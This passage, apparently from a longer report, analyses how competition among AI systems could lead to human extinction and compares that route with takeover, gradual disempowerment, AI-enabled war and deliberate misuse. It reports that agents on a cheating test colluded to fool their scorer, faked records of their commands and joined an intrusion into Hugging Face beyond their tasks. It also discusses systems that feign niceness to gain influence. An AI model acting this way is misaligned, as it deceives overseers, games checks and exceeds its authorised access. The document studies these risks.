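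He thinks such a policy would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top level. A singleton could be an AI system that had defeated all its rivals or a democratic world government. Companies and AI systems could still compete beneath it, as long as the singleton could stop them from competing in ways that threatened everyone.

A singleton could change what selection favours without banning every selfish system. If systems that ignored people made 10 per cent more copies of themselves than systems that helped people, blocking one in eleven of the selfish systems' copies would cancel the advantage. The bonus for helpful AI in Lo and Zhao's model works in a similar way, but it depends on people having something that AI systems want, whereas a singleton could block copies even if people had nothing to offer.

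A singleton might be cruel or mistaken, and no outside power could correct it. Foreign armies have overthrown dictators, and refugees have escaped them by crossing borders, but neither would be possible under a world government. If it decided to use farmland for computing, people would have nowhere else to grow food.

Timing is also difficult. A singleton formed before anyone understood AI well might make bad rules permanent. If nobody tried to form one until the competition had become dangerous, the most ruthless systems might already be strong enough to block it or control it.

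### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes that many AI systems with different goals could, with human help, police one another by banding together against any system that tried to dominate the others. He calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state that protects people in return for some of their power.

The idea comes partly from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied how humans resist would-be tyrants. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and has his pick of mates. Humans can form coalitions against such a male, and weapons let a physically weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks isn't sure that AI systems would have an equivalent to these weapons, because a very robust system might have few vulnerabilities for weaker systems to attack.

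An AI Leviathan also fails if one member becomes stronger than all the others combined. Suppose ten industries start out equally strong, and nine of them double in strength every two years while the tenth doubles every year. The tenth would be stronger than the other nine combined after about six years and four months. The coalition would have to act before then, and each member would have a reason to let the others do the fighting.

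Hendrycks also worries that the AI systems might unite against people. He therefore wants the Leviathan to depend on humans, and compares this to the relationship between corals and the algae that live inside them. The coral shelters the algae, which can give it up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make. But people would have little to offer advanced AI systems, so the dependence would have to be artificial. Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems that find a way around it.

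To protect people from industrial expansion as well as war, the Leviathan's members would have to act against harm to people, not only against attacks on one another.

### How AI agents have worked together

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how quickly AI systems can organise. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt worked with them on contract.

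OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to break into software. It meant to keep them isolated, but many had accidentally impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages, and one agent used the store to set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. About 1,200 eventually joined, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

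The agents aimed to fool the program they believed would check how they had solved their tasks. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and the agents developed signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, but they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

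Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. For example, several volunteered to try to crash the programs they were supposed to break into and see whether easier versions would load instead. This apparent altruism may not have required much sacrifice, since other agents deliberately recruited volunteers that had little of their budget left, and told some of them that they had already spoiled their own chances of passing.

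About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring program worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but gave reasons for joining, such as wanting to help their peers. At least one agent refused. The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the enormous transcripts, so some of their figures are approximate.

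The agents also learned to fake records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands whose recorded output was false. Wijk and colleagues found only small examples, but they couldn't rule out having missed larger ones. An agreement between AI systems that relied on inspecting one another's records would have to withstand the same tricks.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can cause harm. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete or stay apart. The Hugging Face intrusion is mostly an example of collusion. It provides little evidence about whether rivals would make peace, because one agent's passing score took nothing away from another's.

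The donation game run by Vallinder and Hughes comes closer to testing that, because its agents competed to survive. Whether they became more cooperative depended on the underlying model. Rival AI industries might run on different models, which could make it harder for them to trust one another. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with a wide range of designs so that they can't easily unite against people, but the same variety could make it harder for them to agree to stop competing.

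## How this route differs from other routes to extinction

Competition among AI systems could lead them to take the land, water and air that people need, but a single AI system with no rivals could take them too. Darwinian competition might therefore be a separate danger, or only one cause of dangers that people already worry about.

Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, divides the commonly discussed risks from AI into people using AI to do harm and AI systems taking over in pursuit of their own goals. Industries that expand over farmland don't fit neatly into either category, since nobody is using them as weapons and they may never need to seize power.

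### Four other routes

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares warn of superintelligent AI whose goals leave no room for people. Soares's institute says such a system would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", as quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). Deaths caused by a superintelligent AI can therefore be collateral damage too, but the danger doesn't depend on earlier competition having selected for ruthless systems. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, which Estep traces to Omohundro and Bostrom, almost any fixed goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, improve itself and prevent people from switching it off.

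*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system plotting to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For over a century, about 60 per cent of economic output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work, most of that income would disappear unless someone redistributed wealth, and a government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to please its citizens. People might stay rich for a while as their share of the economy shrank, until AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.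 The Darwinian argument needs progress only until machines can run mines and factories without people.

States could also destroy humanity in a war fought with AI. In one story in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the war that follows kills everyone. The result is the same whether the system retaliates automatically or officials have orders to act on its warnings.

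Finally, people could use AI to kill everyone on purpose. Critch and Tsimerman imagine groups that rehearse a worldwide attack in detailed computer simulations until they have solved every problem that would normally make such a plan fail. Some members want to punish humanity for past genocides, while others want to end human suffering or clear the way for AI. AI systems that obeyed these people perfectly would make the attack more likely to succeed.

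### Deaths with and without intent

Critch and Tsimerman use a decision tree to sort every way that AI could kill all or almost all humans into five classes. The first is unintentional deaths. The other four are deaths intended by states, other institutions (such as companies), individuals, and AI systems. A scenario that fits more than one class goes into the earliest one in this order.

If someone sets out to kill a few people and almost everyone dies as a result, Critch and Tsimerman count all the deaths as intentional. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, and give the example of a single murder that leads to a mass killing as collateral damage.

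They class their story of starvation under a machine economy as unintentional and their story of an automated war between nations as intentional. The expansion and war versions of the Darwinian argument would therefore seem to belong in different classes, even though the same rivalry could lead to either. But their rule for the intentional class requires an intent to kill at least one person. If two AI systems attacked only each other's power stations, and people died because their water pumps stopped, the deaths would be unintentional. If one system also bombed the engineers who repaired the stations, and the pumps stayed off because no one was left to do the repairs, all the deaths from thirst would count as intentional.

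The rule can be hard to apply to their own stories. The starvation story counts as unintentional even though its machines kill protesters, presumably because those killings don't cause the other deaths. In the war story, governments promote fighting between drones partly because it spares human lives. In a third story, AI systems that run companies build an economy that no longer needs people, then harvest all living things, including humans, for fuel and building materials. The purpose is to get materials, not to kill anyone, but harvesting a person is still an action aimed at that person, so the death isn't collateral.

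Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which competition for land could also cause. If housing and food became so expensive that each generation was half the size of the one before, a population of 8 billion would fall below 5,000 in 21 generations, without anyone having to starve. At 25 years per generation, that would take more than five centuries.

Intent matters for prevention because people can deter or disarm someone who wants to kill. When no one intends the deaths, there may be no culprit to stop, and governments would have to limit the activity that causes them.

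### Two earlier accounts of many AI systems

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe involving many AI systems and something much like natural selection. The first of its two parts begins with people using AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, or a company might raise its profits by manipulating customers. People would fix such problems for a while, but the system would eventually become too complicated for them to correct.

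In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Christiano compares them to growth-obsessed companies and corrupt bureaucrats, which tend to gain power unless competitors or regulators hold them back. At first these systems do useful work and look harmless. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Later, during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, some automated systems fail, others fail in response, and people can't regain control. Christiano expects a lot of destruction but doesn't say everyone dies, so extinction would require a further step, such as the loss of farmland.

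Critch's 2021 post supplies that step in a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Even their directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy. By the time people are sure of the danger, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

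Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which software replaces managers before engineers and one in which it replaces engineers first. In both, regulators can't keep up and people die out. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one person away.

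In a faster version, three automated organisations build factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, and each fills its own as quickly as it can. The organisations never fight, but people still run out of food, water and air.

### If one AI system had all the power

One way to judge how much competition contributes to extinction is to imagine that one of the competing AI systems held all the power and kept the same values. If its goal was to maximise industry and it was indifferent to people, they would probably still die. Critch is sure that a single organisation could cover the Earth with factories, though he thinks competition makes this more likely because it selects for faster producers. In this case, competition might explain why the system existed, but people would die because of its goal.

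If an AI system had no rivals and cared even slightly about people, they would probably survive, because the system would have no one to fall behind or fight. The same system might let people die if it were racing against others, and competition would then be the cause of their deaths.

Removing rival AI systems would save people only if the winner preferred to spare them. Without a race to claim land, a system indifferent to people might leave farmland until last. People might be able to use the extra time to move or regain some control, but the delay wouldn't save them if the system eventually took the farmland too.

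### If the values came from training

Many AI systems might also compete with ruthless values that come from training rather than from selection among lineages. A system whose goal is influence has good reason to perform well in training, since developers are more likely to use a system that does. Developers might therefore reward it without knowing its goal.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Far more goals could lead a system to seek influence than would match what its developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He still thinks it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default.

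If AI systems competed for land, people would die whether or not selection had shaped the systems' values, because a solar farm takes up the same field in both cases.

Estep suggests that AI systems might not need such values, because people pursue resources for them. Companies already raise money, buy computing power and energy, protect their models from attack, and keep improving them. Estep says instrumental convergence predicts these same behaviours, except that here humans carry them out for the AI. He expects humans to hand over more and more decisions as a result. He is sceptical of Hendrycks's argument because many usual features of natural selection seem weak or absent in AI, including a steady supply of truly new variants, large populations and generations that die. He could be right about that, but people could still die if companies kept expanding AI industries, even if the AI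 systems had no desire to expand.

The deaths could therefore happen without selection, but selection would make dangerous values harder to remove. If ruthless systems left 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others, better training that halved their starting share would delay their spread by only about seven generations. If they had no such advantage, the same training would halve their share permanently.

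Training and selection overlap, since training also works by trial and error and keeps what works. Christiano thinks influence-seeking could arise whether this happens inside one computer or across a whole economy. But developers can stop a training run that goes wrong, whereas once many owners are running their own systems, stopping the process requires all of them to act.

### If most competitors cared about people

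Even if most AI systems cared about people, a few that didn't might kill everyone. The majority's ability to protect people would depend partly on what the others were destroying.

Farmland is fairly easy to protect because an AI system that cares about people can buy a field and refuse to sell it. If nine out of ten industries did this, most people might have enough to eat as long as nobody took the land by force. The air and the climate are harder to protect because one industry can ruin them for everyone.

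Suppose that ten equal industries together use 64 times as much energy as humanity does now, and that all of it ends up as waste heat. By the simple formula used earlier, this would warm the Earth by 0.7°C. If all ten kept growing, four more doublings would bring the warming to about 10°C. If nine stopped growing and only the tenth continued, the warming would reach that level after the tenth had doubled a little more than seven times. Restraint by nine of the ten industries would therefore delay the warming by only about three doublings, or three years if the tenth doubled every year.

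The nine could do much more by banding together, as in Hendrycks's AI Leviathan, to stop the tenth during its first three doublings, while the group was still larger than it. People's survival would depend on whether the majority enforced a limit as well as on whether it cared about people.

Critch argues that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies may not be enough to prevent extinction, because competitive pressure would continue. A good objection is that an AI system that faithfully served a company's owners would warn them that the air was becoming unbreathable, and they would presumably tell it to stop or ask their government to intervene. Governments with honest AI advisers would also know that everyone was about to die. In Critch's story, the companies' true goals come from training and are opaque, so the disaster seems to require misaligned AI as well as competition.

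An AI system might do what its owners asked and still harm everyone in the long run. Each company's directors might tell their AI chief executive to stop waiting for approval because delays lose business, while wishing every other company would slow down. People who own none of the companies have even less protection, since an AI system can serve its owners perfectly and let everyone else starve. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system did what it was told.

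So it isn't enough for each system to serve its owner. Systems that cared about people in general and could coordinate to restrain the ruthless minority would probably prevent extinction, unless that minority was already too strong.

### A separate route or a shared cause

Here is how the routes compare. The last column asks whether people would be safe if developers succeeded in aligning one leading system.

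| Route | Intent to kill | AI systems involved | Takeover needed | Is aligning one system enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian competition, expansion version | No | Many | No | No, unless it can restrain its rivals |
| Darwinian competition, war version | Not if they target only machines | Two or more | No | No, unless it can stop the war |
| Takeover by one misaligned system | Possibly | One | Yes | Yes, if no other system can take over |
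| Gradual disempowerment | No | Many | No | No |
| War between states using AI | Usually | Usually two or more | No | No |
| Deliberate misuse by people | Yes | One or more | No | No, if the killers can use another system |

Darwinian competition and gradual disempowerment look very similar in that both are unintentional and involve many agents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control this way. In its example, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive.

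In the Darwinian argument, selection acts on AI systems and favours certain values, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes competition that acts mainly on companies, states and culture, while the AI systems may simply work as intended. For instance, a company that keeps human managers can lose to one that doesn't, even if both use the same AI model.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe cultural evolution, in which ideas and practices compete to spread. An ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, which limits the damage it can do. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could keep the ideology going without human followers. As a small example of AI helping a cultural pattern spread, Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, an emotional, defensive character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations online,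 the posts entered later training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread between separately built AI systems without anyone copying a model's parameters.

The case for calling Darwinian competition a separate route is strongest when each competitor would prefer to spare people but would lose to its rivals if it did. People would be safe if any one of these systems ruled alone. Making each system care a little more about people might not help, because those that acted on it would fall behind. Critch distinguishes between giving every AI system a strong preference for human survival and reducing the pressure to compete. He thinks both are valuable, but when competitors already want to spare people, reducing the pressure matters more.

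In other cases, competition is better understood as a cause that contributes to several routes. It might lead a company to release a system before testing it properly, and that system might then take over by itself. Rival governments might automate their weapons to save a few minutes, or companies might replace their workers and leave them without an income. Competition could also encourage developers to give the public powerful models, which someone might use to plan an attack. In his estimates, Greenblatt treats a race between AI systems similarly, as one reason people might die after a takeover.

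Counting competition as a separate route can make the total risk look too high. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent through takeover and 10 per cent through Darwinian competition. If half of the competition cases also involve a takeover, the 20 per cent already includes them, so the chance of extinction by either route is 25 per cent rather than 30.
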